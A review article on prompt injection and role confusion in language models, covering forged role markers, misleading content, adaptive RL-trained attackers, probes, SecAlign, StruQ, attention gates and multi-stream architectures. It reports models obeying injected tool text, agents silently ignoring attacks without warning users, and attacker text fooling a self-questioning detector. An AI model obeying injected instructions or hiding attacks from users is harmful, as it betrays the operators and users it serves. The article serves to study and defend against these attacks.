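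Fake structure caused errors in Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content rarely did. GPT-5.4 made more errors with misleading content than with fake structure. The comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of fake structure, because the researchers tried several forged formats on each model and reported the most effective one. This strengthens the GPT-5.4 result, since misleading content caused more errors than even the most effective forgery.

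The results explain why an attack that imitates both content and structure works on so many models. Ye and colleagues' claim that style dominates also seems to hold for only some models. However, the rates changed with the wording of the question, so Edelman and colleagues don't claim that a model always uses the same mixture of cues. They also caution against reading the chart as a strict trade-off between the two kinds of cue.

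### A toy model trained in three phases

Edelman and colleagues used a very small model to study why newer models might not have learned the reliable rule, even though companies already train models to resist injections. The small model has two layers and processes artificial conversations made of meaningless tokens. The tokens in user messages and tool messages come from different probability distributions. The assistant's reply also follows a different distribution after a user message than after a tool message, so the model can predict the reply well only if it identifies the source of the previous message.

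Training had three phases, modelled on the training of real chat models.

| Phase | Training data |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 90% of conversations have no markers or role names; the other 10% have both, written in ordinary tokens |
| Instruction tuning | Every message begins and ends with reserved tokens, and its content matches its role |
| Adversarial training | In half of the conversations, a user or tool message has the other role's content, but the reply follows the true role |

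The researchers then tested the model on ordinary conversations and on three kinds of attack.

| Test | After instruction tuning | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | Almost always right | Usually right |
| Misleading content | Fooled | Usually right |
| Fake structure | Almost always right | Fooled |
| Both together | Fooled | Still fooled, slightly less often |

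Adversarial training thus replaced one weakness with another. The model's attention weights, which show how strongly each earlier token influences a prediction, suggest why. After instruction tuning, the model attended mostly to the content of the previous message, but after adversarial training it attended to the latest role name that seemed to begin a message, whether the marker was genuine or forged. A three-layer version behaved similarly.

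#### Why training doesn't correct the error

The two-layer network that the researchers constructed by hand makes the problem easier to see. In simplified form, it calculates a score

z = (1 − w) · C + w · r

and decides that the previous message came from the user if z is positive and from a tool if z is negative. C measures the evidence from content. A token that is four times as likely in user messages as in tool messages contributes log 4, or about 1.4, while a token more typical of tools contributes a negative number. C is a weighted average of these contributions. The value r comes from a role name and is +1 for "user" and −1 for "tool". The weight w, between 0 and 1, determines how much the network relies on structure.

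The network must also choose which role name to read, since the word "user" can appear anywhere. It looks for names that follow the start of a message and gives each one a value of

s = s(genuine) + η · s(forged).

The two terms on the right indicate whether a genuine or a forged marker comes just before the name. Forged markers have no effect on the network when η is 0 and the same effect as genuine ones when η is 1.

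In a conversation without forged markers, s(forged) is zero, so η has no effect on the result. The last two phases of training contain no forged markers. Adversarial training can increase w, which makes the network rely more on structure, but it does not push η down. Pretraining even teaches the network to rely on markers made of ordinary tokens, because those markers were always accurate in the pretraining data.

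This argument shows that a safe rule and an unsafe one fit the training data equally well. It doesn't prove that training will produce the unsafe one, and Edelman and colleagues don't claim that their trained model uses exactly these calculations.

### The same experiment on Qwen3.5-27B

To check whether the pattern holds in a real model, Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on the "Who Said What" task. They trained one version to resist misleading content and another to resist fake structure. They tested both on attacks and a wording of the question that had not appeared in training. One attack imitated Qwen's own markers. The table shows how often each version named the right role.

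| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on fake structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged markers in Qwen's format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forged markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

The original Qwen model scored 0% on every attack. A model that was guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right about half the time, so Qwen must have followed the false cues consistently.

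Each kind of training worked perfectly against new attacks of the same kind, including forged formats the model had never encountered, but gave little or no protection against the other kind. Training on misleading content helped somewhat against forged markers in foreign formats, but not at all against forged markers in the model's own format, which an attacker would most likely copy.

This may explain how a recent model can resist most known injections and still fail against a well-made forgery. A company that trains its model mainly on injections written in plain language would repeat the adversarial phase of the toy experiment. The test measured only how the model answered a question about authorship, not whether it then followed the injected text. The researchers also did not try the obvious remedy of training a version against both kinds of attack at once. They accept that future models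 may overcome these particular attacks through such training, but they expect the result to be brittle, since a model could again learn a rule that fits the examples but is not reliable.

### Conflicting instructions without an attacker

Cues other than the role also influence models when nobody is trying to deceive them. An instruction's source normally determines its position in the conversation, the role of its message, and often a label in the text, such as a line introducing it as the operator's policy. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied these three separately while keeping the instructions' wording fixed.

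The researchers created 1,080 scenarios in which up to five sources give incompatible instructions. In one, the operator (the company running the agent), a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note each specify a different capitalisation style for the field names in some data. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, used the style from the tool result. They tested 14 open models from three families, most of them with and without reasoning, for a total of 26 configurations, and used code to score nearly 1.9 million replies. The percentages below cover only replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

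| Model family | First of two instructions wins, same message | First of two instructions wins, separate messages | Operator's instruction, sent first, beats a later one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 72% to 90% | 25% to 48% | 6% to 17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 80% to 95% | 23% to 63% | 12% to 42% |
| gpt-oss | 75% to 76% | 53% | 63% to 76% |

#### The effect of a message boundary

The first two columns compare an instruction from the user with one from a saved note. Both instructions had the user role, so the columns differ only in whether the two shared a message. When they did, every model usually followed the first instruction. When they were in separate messages, models followed the first one much less often, and Qwen 3 usually did not follow it. Models therefore respond to genuine message boundaries, although forged ones can also mislead them.

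This may help explain why, in the tests by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, some models followed an instruction less often after it moved from a shared user message to its own system message. Some or all of the drop may have come from the new boundary rather than the system label. Laddha and colleagues did not test those models, so this is only a possible explanation.

#### The effect of the role

In the last column, Qwen models mostly followed whichever instruction came later, while gpt-oss mostly followed the operator's instruction, which was in the system message for Qwen and the developer message for gpt-oss. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank roles, which could explain the difference, but the families also differ in chat format and other aspects of training. In addition, gpt-oss sometimes took no action. When the researchers counted those replies too, the operator's share fell to 51% on gpt-oss-120b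 and 35% on gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 30% on the largest Qwen 3.5 model.

Laddha and colleagues also sent the operator's instruction in a user message, with the same label in the text. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, models in all 26 configurations followed the instruction less often when it was in the real system message than when it was in the user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. This drop may come from the instruction's position relative to the tool descriptions, which also changed because the chat templates put those descriptions in the system message. No configuration showed such a drop in tasks that offered no tools and only concerned the format of an answer. In those tasks, gpt-oss followed the instruction 11 to 14 points more often when it was in the real developer message than when it was in the labelled text.

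A model that prefers later instructions, such as Qwen 3, may follow an injected instruction because of its position, even if the attacker doesn't imitate another role. In an agent's input, tool results come after the system message and usually after the user's request. Role confusion is therefore not the only reason a model might follow a tool result over its operator. However, the study used short, harmless instructions, and a model may treat a real attack differently.

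The models seldom mentioned the conflict between their instructions. Laddha and colleagues searched the replies for phrases typical of noting a conflict or hedging, and found them in at most 2.9% of replies in any configuration. Illendula and colleagues saw similar silence from agents that had read forged reasoning.

### Comparing the model's role with the true one

Most language model failures are hard to detect automatically because software has no correct answer to check against. Mistakes about roles are an exception, because the server assembles the conversation and can record which message each token belongs to. If the server could also detect which role the model assigns to each token, any mismatch would be a warning sign.

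#### Asking the model

The simplest way to find out who a model thinks wrote a piece of text is to ask it. Edelman and colleagues quoted parts of tool results to Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B and asked, as the user, whether the user had sent them. Both models recognised the tool results in all 1,000 conversations without an attack, and attributed part of the tool result to someone else in all 1,000 conversations with one. Each model misattributed all the injections that fooled it and no others, so its answers about authorship matched its behaviour. This supports the use of such questions in the "Who Said What" test.

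As a defence, the method is slow because the model has to answer extra questions about everything it reads. It is also easy to defeat because the detector relies on the same model that the attacker has already misled. When the attacker's text included an instruction about how to answer such questions, the share of attacks detected fell from 100% to 0% on Gemma and to 25% on Qwen.

#### A probe trained on random tokens

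Edelman and colleagues therefore turned to linear probes, which Ye and colleagues had used to study role confusion but not to detect attacks. A probe reads activations the model computes anyway, so it adds very little computation, and an attacker can't simply dictate its output through instructions.

The training data consisted of artificial conversations with genuine markers and a plausible order of turns. The researchers filled the messages with random tokens from the model's vocabulary, so only the structure indicated who was speaking. The probe learned to predict from each token's activations whether the token was in a tool result or in a message from the user or assistant, and its training data contained no injections.

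To check a tool result, the software computes the probability for every token t in it and raises an alarm if the highest one exceeds a threshold τ:

max P(not a tool result | hₜ) > τ

Here hₜ stands for the token's activations. The researchers used the maximum because an attacker could lower an average by surrounding the injection with harmless text.

A useful detector must also rarely flag harmless text. An agent may read hundreds of tool results a day, so a false-positive rate of 1% would cause several false alarms daily. The researchers therefore compared methods at false-positive rates between 0% and 1%. On both Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, the new probe detected more than 99% of the attacks with no false alarms. It also caught all the attacks that told the model how to answer questions about authorship.

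The alternatives performed worse than the probe trained on random tokens. They included probes modelled on those of Ye and colleagues, which did worse even though the researchers tried more than 100 versions for each model and kept the best. Two other probes were trained directly on examples of injections. The one trained only on injections that imitate content did worse than the one that also saw forged markers. Random tokens may work better because they leave the probe no typical wording to memorise, though the experiments don't isolate this reason.

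The test set had only about 2,150 clean samples, drawn from AgentDojo, the researchers' own tasks and a public collection of agent conversations. The probe raised no false alarms on these samples, but if they are independent, the true rate could still be about 0.14%. The researchers left out attacks that failed in all eight attempts, on the reasonable grounds that the model could handle those without the probe. None of the test attacks came from someone who had searched for text that would evade the probe.

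#### What the probe reads

The probe learned from conversations in which every marker was genuine, so it could have learned to read the true role. It would then never flag an injection, because the injected text really is part of a tool result. Instead, it treated forged user messages much like genuine ones. The information it reads in the activations must therefore follow the misleading cues, as the model's behaviour does. The correct role might still be present in a part of the activations that this probe doesn't use.

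#### Attacks that the probe can't detect

Edelman and colleagues point out that their probe detects only role spoofing. If text on a web page leads a model to act on a false claim without imitating another role, the model may correctly attribute the text to the tool and still follow it, so the probe would find no disagreement. The false classification rules in *Reasoning Hijacking* might go undetected for this reason.

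The probe also only separates tool results from everything else. Ye and colleagues put forged reasoning in a user message, and the probe groups user text and model reasoning together as "not a tool result". Detecting that attack would require a probe that distinguishes user text from the model's own reasoning, which they found difficult on some models.

### Probes in Anthropic's products

Anthropic uses probes against prompt injection in many of its products. According to Anthropic, the probes inspect tool results before Claude acts on them and flag "content that looks like an injected instruction". This description suggests that they detect injections in general, and Anthropic does not say that they compare the role Claude assigns to a piece of text with its true role. They could therefore catch attacks that don't impersonate anyone, but they might miss instructions that don't look like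 injections.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports further tests with the same method. Gray Swan built an automated attacker and trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. The attacker then made 200 attempts in each scenario. The results below are for models with reasoning switched on.

| Model and date of the test | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, probes | Scenarios with a success, no probes | Scenarios with a success, probes |
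|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, July | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, September | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

In each row, the probes prevented between two thirds and seven eighths of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. The rows from different months are not comparable. In September, Anthropic also ran a classifier for cyberattacks, which redirected many requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. That model answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1, so the last row mostly measures Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

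The probes helped less when Claude operated a computer through its graphical interface. In July, they lowered the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 in these tasks only from 7.14% to 5.11%.

These reductions are smaller than the 99% detection rate that Edelman and colleagues reported, but their test contained only role spoofing, while Gray Swan's attacker had many attempts and could use any kind of injection. Neither the company nor the researchers have published results for both kinds of probe on the same attacks.

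Anthropic uses probes together with a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. The classifier is part of auto mode, which was the default in the programming tool Claude Code by September. In July's web browsing tests, 3.70% of injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 without safeguards, and none succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios with auto mode on. Because the classifier examines what Claude is about to do, it can block a harmful action even if the injected text didn't imitate anyone and the probes missed it.

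## Training and architectures that mark each token's source

The probe that Edelman and colleagues built detects when a model has misidentified who wrote a text. Other researchers try to prevent the error. Some train the model to treat text differently depending on which side of a reserved token it falls. Others change the network so that every token carries a mark of its source that an attacker's text cannot alter.

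### StruQ: instructions and data as separate inputs

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gave language models an interface like the parameterised queries that protect databases. The developer supplies the instruction and the data separately, and a program called the front end joins them with reserved tokens. The front end also deletes any text in the data that spells one of these tokens. It repeats the deletion until none remain, because deleting one token could join the halves of another.

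The model still receives a single sequence, so it has to learn what the reserved tokens mean. Chen and colleagues start with a base model and an ordinary instruction-tuning dataset, in which each example has an instruction, some data and a good response. They hide a second instruction in the data of up to half the examples but keep the original response as the target.

| Share of examples | What follows the original data |
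|---|---|
| 50% | Nothing |
| 25% | The instruction and data of another example |
| 25% | A fake response between imitation markers, then the instruction and data of another example |

The hidden instructions come from the same dataset as the genuine ones, so the model can't recognise them by subject or style and has to learn from their location. BIPIA, a similar defence from the same period, instead used injections that people had written for the purpose. A stock phrase about ignoring earlier instructions succeeded against BIPIA's model 5% of the time on BIPIA's own test set and 54% of the time on StruQ's. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model learned to ignore a certain kind of instruction rather than instructions in a certain place.

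They tested StruQ on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B with 208 examples whose data contained a request to print a particular word.

| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Fake response with the real markers | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Text refined by a second language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Text optimised with the model's gradients (GCG) | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

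StruQ hardly changed the quality of ordinary answers. It stopped nearly every handwritten attack but only some of the attacks optimised by a program. One of these, GCG, needs access to the model's weights and about 256,000 queries per example, so it represents a worst case rather than a typical attack.

StruQ is for programs that call a model, such as an e-mail sorter. Chen and colleagues don't expect people in a chat window to mark which parts of their messages are instructions and which are data.

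### SecAlign: learning which answer to avoid

StruQ teaches the model only what to say. If x is an input with an injection and y₊ is the response to the genuine instruction, training minimises

loss = −log p(y₊ | x).

StruQ trains the model only on responses it should give. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) adds a response it should avoid, y₋, which obeys the injection. In one example, the developer asks for a Python function, and the data describes a test for prime numbers but also asks whether dinosaurs exist. The desired response, y₊, is the function, and y₋ is an answer about dinosaurs. No person has to judge which is better, because the model should never obey instructions in the data.

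The model then learns from the pair by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training models on preferences:

loss = −log σ( β log [p(y₊ | x) / p₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [p(y₋ | x) / p₀(y₋ | x)] )

Here p₀ is the model before this training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from p₀. The loss falls as the good response becomes more likely relative to the bad one.

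Chen and colleagues trained SecAlign models on only two simple kinds of injection. None of the handwritten attacks they tested succeeded, and optimised attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, less than a quarter of the rate against StruQ. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) also describes SecAlign as resisting almost all GCG attacks, but it presents new attacks, designed around the target model's architecture, that break defences based on fine-tuning.

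Some released models have been trained this way. OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini with its instruction hierarchy, which the StruQ researchers regard as a generalisation of their method. The SecAlign researchers later released Meta-SecAlign-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with an improved version of SecAlign.

### What models learn instead of roles

Ye and colleagues took the distinction between recognising roles and memorising attacks from *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary tests can't show which of the two a model is doing, because training and test sets usually put every attack in the less trusted role.

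They checked this on a version of GPT-3.5 that they had fine-tuned with data modelled on the instruction hierarchy. Each system message told the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice. The researchers then added a sentence cancelling the restrictions to either the user's message or the system message. Only the system message has the authority to cancel them.

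| Model | Refusals, sentence in the user message | Refusals, sentence in the system message |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 | 100% | 74% |
| After fine-tuning | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The original model responded differently, at least some of the time, depending on who had written the sentence. After fine-tuning, it refused almost regardless of the writer. In a conventional test, which puts the sentence only in the user message, both models would have looked nearly perfect.

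#### Two shortcuts

Wang and colleagues wanted to study roles without giving the model attack phrases to memorise, so they trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples. In each, the user's text could be either data or a request. In one example, the system message asks whether the answer to a question will be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, the user writes, "What if humans could live forever?", and the right reply is "Hypothetical". They tested the model on attacks from online games in which players try to extract a secret or gain access without a password.

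The trained model had learned to associate certain tasks with the system role. When the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages, its output largely stayed the same. After they added swapped examples to the training data, the model resisted 72% of hijacking attempts, up from 33%, and 96% of attempts to extract the system message, also up from 33%.

The improved model turned out to rely on another shortcut. It seemed to give special authority to the text nearest the beginning of the input and to treat the rest of the system message much like the user's text. Developers often begin a system message with a general remark, such as a statement that the model is an AI assistant. In one test, inserting such a remark before the main instruction lowered the share of attacks the model resisted from 100% to below 50%. Inserting meaningless tokens had a similar effect, as did changing only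 the numbers that encode each token's position. General remarks inserted after the main instruction did much less damage.

A later study, *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that preference training can also produce shortcuts. Meta-SecAlign-70B solved 92.2% of school maths problems when the prompt contained only the problem, but 2.0% when one solved example came first. With examples in the prompt, it often answered one of them instead of the final question. In a conversation that began with Thai food, the user next asked how to prepare the food named in attached data, chocolate chip cookies, and the model gave a recipe for Pad Thai. When the user then asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, the model returned to the Pad Thai recipe.

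Shilov and colleagues attribute such failures to training on single-turn conversations. A preference for the earliest instruction, like the one Wang and colleagues found, would produce much the same failures.

#### A gap in the position numbers

Adding examples against each shortcut can continue indefinitely. Wang and colleagues instead strengthened a signal that always corresponds to the role. If the last system token has position k, they give the first user token the position

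k + 1 + d

instead of k + 1. They used gaps d of 256 or 512. Text within each message keeps its normal spacing, but every user token is now more than d positions from every system token. The model still needs fine-tuning to learn what the gap means.

The table compares fine-tuning with and without the gap on the original training data, before the exchanged examples. Higher figures are better.

| Attacks resisted | Llama-3-8B, no gap | Llama-3-8B, gap | Gemma-2-9B, no gap | Gemma-2-9B, gap |
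|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf, ignore | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| TensorTrust, extraction | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| TensorTrust, hijacking | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap helped most against extraction. It also reduced the effect of text placed before the main instruction, and answers to ordinary inputs stayed about as accurate. Training the reserved tokens' vectors instead of using the gap made little difference.

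Even with the gap, most hijacking attempts on Llama succeeded. The experiments also had only one boundary, between a system message and a user message. An agent's input can contain dozens of messages with several roles, and a single gap size would not by itself show which role comes next.

### Marking every token

Position gaps tell the network where a section begins. A role embedding labels each token directly. Normally a token y has the same starting vector, Embed(y), wherever it comes from. With role embeddings, the software adds a second vector for the role r:

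x = Embed(y) + eᵣ

The attacker can choose the words, and therefore y, but the software that assembles the conversation sets r. Shilov and colleagues describe two designs of this kind. In Instructional Segment Embedding, by Wu and colleagues, the model learns the added vectors during training. ASIDE, by Zverev and colleagues, rotates the vectors of untrusted tokens by a fixed angle instead of adding anything.

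Changing the vectors can also damage what the model has already learned. When Shilov and colleagues applied ASIDE to gpt-oss-20b, the modified model completed 9 of 95 AgentDojo tasks, compared with 60 for the original. It often wrote that it was fetching a file but then made no tool call. ASIDE was not designed for reasoning models, and they tried several ways to adapt it, so the poor result may be due more to the adaptation than to role marking in general.

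### Attention gates

Shilov and colleagues control how information moves between tokens rather than changing the token vectors. A transformer layer contains many attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights, which normally add up to 1, to the tokens before it and combines their information accordingly. Heads specialise, and earlier research found that under prompt injection some of them shift weight from the user's instruction to the attacker's.

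Heads of Security assigns each token to one of three channels. (These mark trust, unlike the channels in Harmony, which mark purpose.)

| Channel | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Trusted | System and user messages, and the model's own output |
| Untrusted | Tool results, or any other text the developer chooses |
| Template | The tokens that mark roles and message boundaries |

Each head learns a gate for every pair of channels. Suppose the head would normally give the token at position j a weight aⱼ. If c is the channel of the token doing the reading and cⱼ is the channel of the token it reads, the new weight is

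ãⱼ = aⱼ · σ(g(c, cⱼ)) / Σ aₘ · σ(g(c, cₘ)), summed over all positions m.

The function σ turns the learned value g into a multiplier between 0 and 1, and the division makes the weights add up to 1 again. For example, suppose a head gives 45% of its attention to the user's request, 45% to an injected instruction and 10% to template tokens. With multipliers of 1, 0.1 and 0.9, these become 0.45, 0.045 and 0.09. Dividing by their sum gives the request about 77% of the attention, the injection 8% and the template 15%.

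For Llama-3.3-70B, training adjusts 46,080 parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, whereas SecAlign adjusts 349 million. The training data and objective follow SecAlign's improved recipe.

#### Results in agent tasks

AgentDyn, in the table below, is another benchmark of injections against agents. The completion rates are for tasks without an attack.

| Llama-3.3-70B | Original | SecAlign | Gates |
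|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, attack success | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo, tasks completed | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| AgentDyn, attack success | 18.5% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| AgentDyn, tasks completed | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |

The gates gave the lowest attack success rates, but on AgentDyn the agent completed only about half as many tasks as the original model. They avoided SecAlign's trouble with solved examples. With one in the prompt, the gated model solved 93.2% of the school maths problems, compared with 93.7% for the original model.

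In gpt-oss-20b, letting each attention head learn its own gates stopped more attacks than reducing every head's attention to untrusted text equally. At about the same rate of task completion, 1.1% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded with learned gates, compared with 11.1% with equal reduction. A stronger equal reduction stopped more attacks, but the agent could then no longer use its tool results well.

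Most heads learned to attend less to untrusted text, while a minority learned to attend more. To find out what this minority does, Shilov and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b to summarise e-mails and flag any injected instructions. The original model flagged 11% of the injections. It flagged 3% with all gates active and 28% with only the minority's gates active. All versions followed fewer than 1% of these injections. A gated agent may therefore ignore an attack without warning the user, like the silent agents in the experiments by Illendula and colleagues.

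The gates also changed how gpt-oss-20b represented roles. Shilov and colleagues trained Ye and colleagues' role probes on the model with and without the gates. With the gates, the probes identified tool results more accurately, and injected text had lower Userness.

#### Where the gates apply

The developer has to decide which text is untrusted. This is easy when the model is summarizing a web page, but some tasks require an agent to follow outside instructions, such as the steps for installing a program. The serving software must also track the channel of every token. The method needs attention weights between pairs of tokens, which some newer kinds of layer, including some in Qwen3.5, don't compute.

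### A separate stream for each role

The designs above still put all messages into one sequence. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sequence with a table. Each role has its own column, or stream, and each row is one time step. At every step, the model reads one new token from each input stream and writes one to each output stream. A dash means a stream has nothing to add.

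| Step | User (input) | Document (input) | Reasoning (output) | Answer (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | summarise | Revenue | – | – |
| 2 | this | grew | summary | – |
| 3 | report | 15% | finance | Revenue |

In this simplified example, the model starts its answer while the user is still typing. The word "Revenue" in the third row can depend on anything in the first two rows, including the document, but not on "15%", which arrives in the same step and isn't available until the fourth.

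Two changes to the network make this possible. Each token's vector includes a learned stream embedding,

x = Embed(y) + eₕ,

where h is the stream. This works like a role embedding. The network also uses a rule for which tokens can read each other. A token at step t can attend to a token at step τ if

τ < t,

whichever streams the two are in. Each stream counts its own positions from zero. For H streams, the probability of the whole table is then

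p = ∏ₕ ∏ₜ p(yₜ⁽ʰ⁾ | all tokens at earlier steps in all H streams).

Su and colleagues developed the format partly for speed. An ordinary chat model can't process new input while it generates output, so a correction from the user has no effect until the model finishes or is interrupted. A multi-stream version of Qwen3-4B solved school maths problems about as accurately as a single-stream version, with 28% less delay. Generating several tokens per step takes little extra time, because moving the model's weights through memory is the main limit on speed.

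#### Prompt injection results

For the security tests, Su and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on about 48,000 rewritten examples from Alpaca, a public instruction-tuning dataset. The system message, user input and answer had separate streams. For comparison, they trained the same base models on the same data in a single stream. The training data contained no attacks. In the multi-stream tests, they put the attacks in the user stream.

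| Attack success rate | Qwen2.5-7B, single stream | Qwen2.5-7B, multi-stream | Qwen3-4B, single stream | Qwen3-4B, multi-stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ injections at the end of the data | 76.0% | 42.2% | 80.7% | 41.9% |
| TensorTrust, hijacking | 75.6% | 54.8% | 74.6% | 47.1% |
| Gandalf, password extraction | 97.6% | 96.2% | 98.8% | 95.7% |

On the StruQ injections, the success rate fell by 34 points for the larger model and 39 for the smaller. Since the training data contained no attacks, this improvement came from the format. But more than 40% of these simple injections still worked, and results on the password test barely changed.

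The attention rule doesn't support Su and colleagues' claim that malicious user text "structurally cannot override system-level instructions", because every output stream can read all earlier text from every input stream, including the attacker's. The stream embedding marks where the text came from, but the model still has to learn to act on that information. Su and colleagues mention one-way connections between streams and partial isolation as future work. Either could limit what untrusted text can reach, but it would also limit how the model can use that text.

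The models followed instructions about as well as before. On IFEval, a test with requirements such as a word limit, the smaller model met every requirement in 49.7% of prompts with streams and 39.6% without. Under stricter scoring, the rates were nearly equal, at 35.9% and 35.7%.

#### Training data and hardware

Conversations in which several people and programs write at once are scarce, so Su and colleagues had a language model create the training data. For the security experiments, Qwen3-Next-80B rewrote the examples and checked that no answer relied on words the user had not yet typed. Training took three passes through the data, and the paper lists four Nvidia B200 processors for the experiments.

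The researchers also used 3,864 synthetic conversations to convert Qwen3.5-27B to ten streams, eight of them for reasoning, which shows that an existing model can learn the format from little data. They acknowledge that their models and datasets are small by current standards. A company that adopted streams would have to repeat much of its later training in the new format and adapt its serving software.

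### Forged markers

Edelman and colleagues object that the studies of role embeddings, position gaps and separate streams report better resistance to injections but did not test forged special tokens. This is a serious omission because such forgeries worked well in the group's own experiments.

For multi-stream models, the objection is only partly right. The StruQ tests that Su and colleagues used include an attack that adds a fake response and exploits knowledge of the application's template. But the table above combines this attack with three simpler ones, so the combined rate doesn't show how well streams resist imitation. Forged markers might matter less in a format that needs no markers between roles, but both models started from ordinary pretraining, which may have taught them to recognise written role labels.

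Marking each token's source should help in principle, even if the tokenizer defence fails. If faulty software turned a forged marker into a genuine reserved token, the marker would still have the embedding of an untrusted source. But the model also has to rely on this mark over misleading cues. In a toy experiment by Edelman and colleagues, training on ordinary conversations didn't teach the model to do so. Su and colleagues trained on the same kind of conversation, which could explain why so many injections still succeeded.

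Training models to resist imitated markers can work, at least in a simple setting. Chen and colleagues attacked StruQ with markers that differed slightly from the real ones, for example in capitalisation or spacing, so that the front end's filter missed them. These attacks succeeded 61% to 93% of the time on undefended models but at most 1% of the time with StruQ. However, the models were small and the injected instructions were only to print a word, which is an easier test than a convincing forged conversation with an agent.

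### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most results so far come from fixed collections of attacks, but a real attacker can adapt to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger, adaptive attacks got past published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Shilov and colleagues cite it as a reason that no finite set of tests can establish that any defence, including their own, is secure.

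Their experiments show that the choice of attacker can matter a lot. They used RL-Hammer, which trains a small language model by reinforcement learning to rewrite injections, rewarding it whenever the target follows the injection. They trained several attackers against different targets on 310 InjecAgent cases and tested them on 100 others. The last column gives the result of the most successful attacker against each model.

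| Model | Fixed attacks | Best trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-20b with SecAlign | 0% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-20b with gates | 0% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign | 5% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with gates | 0% | 1% |

All three versions of gpt-oss-20b look perfectly secure against the fixed attacks, but the trained attackers reveal clear differences in their security. For comparison, the best attacker succeeded 36% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

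The low figures for gates may partly reflect weak attackers. An attacker learns from its successes, and the one trained against the gated gpt-oss-20b succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts. The attacker that did best against the gates had trained on the SecAlign version, where it could learn more. Attackers trained with a better method might therefore find injections that these missed.

The gates failed more often when the attacker could use the model's weights. Shilov and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol improve a gradient-based attack on their own defence over 50 rounds, then ran it against the original, SecAlign and gated versions of gpt-oss-20b. The attack eventually succeeded 50% of the time on each version. On AgentDojo, reaching that rate took about 6 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per example with gates, roughly three times the 2.2 to 2.3 × 10¹⁶ needed for the other two versions.
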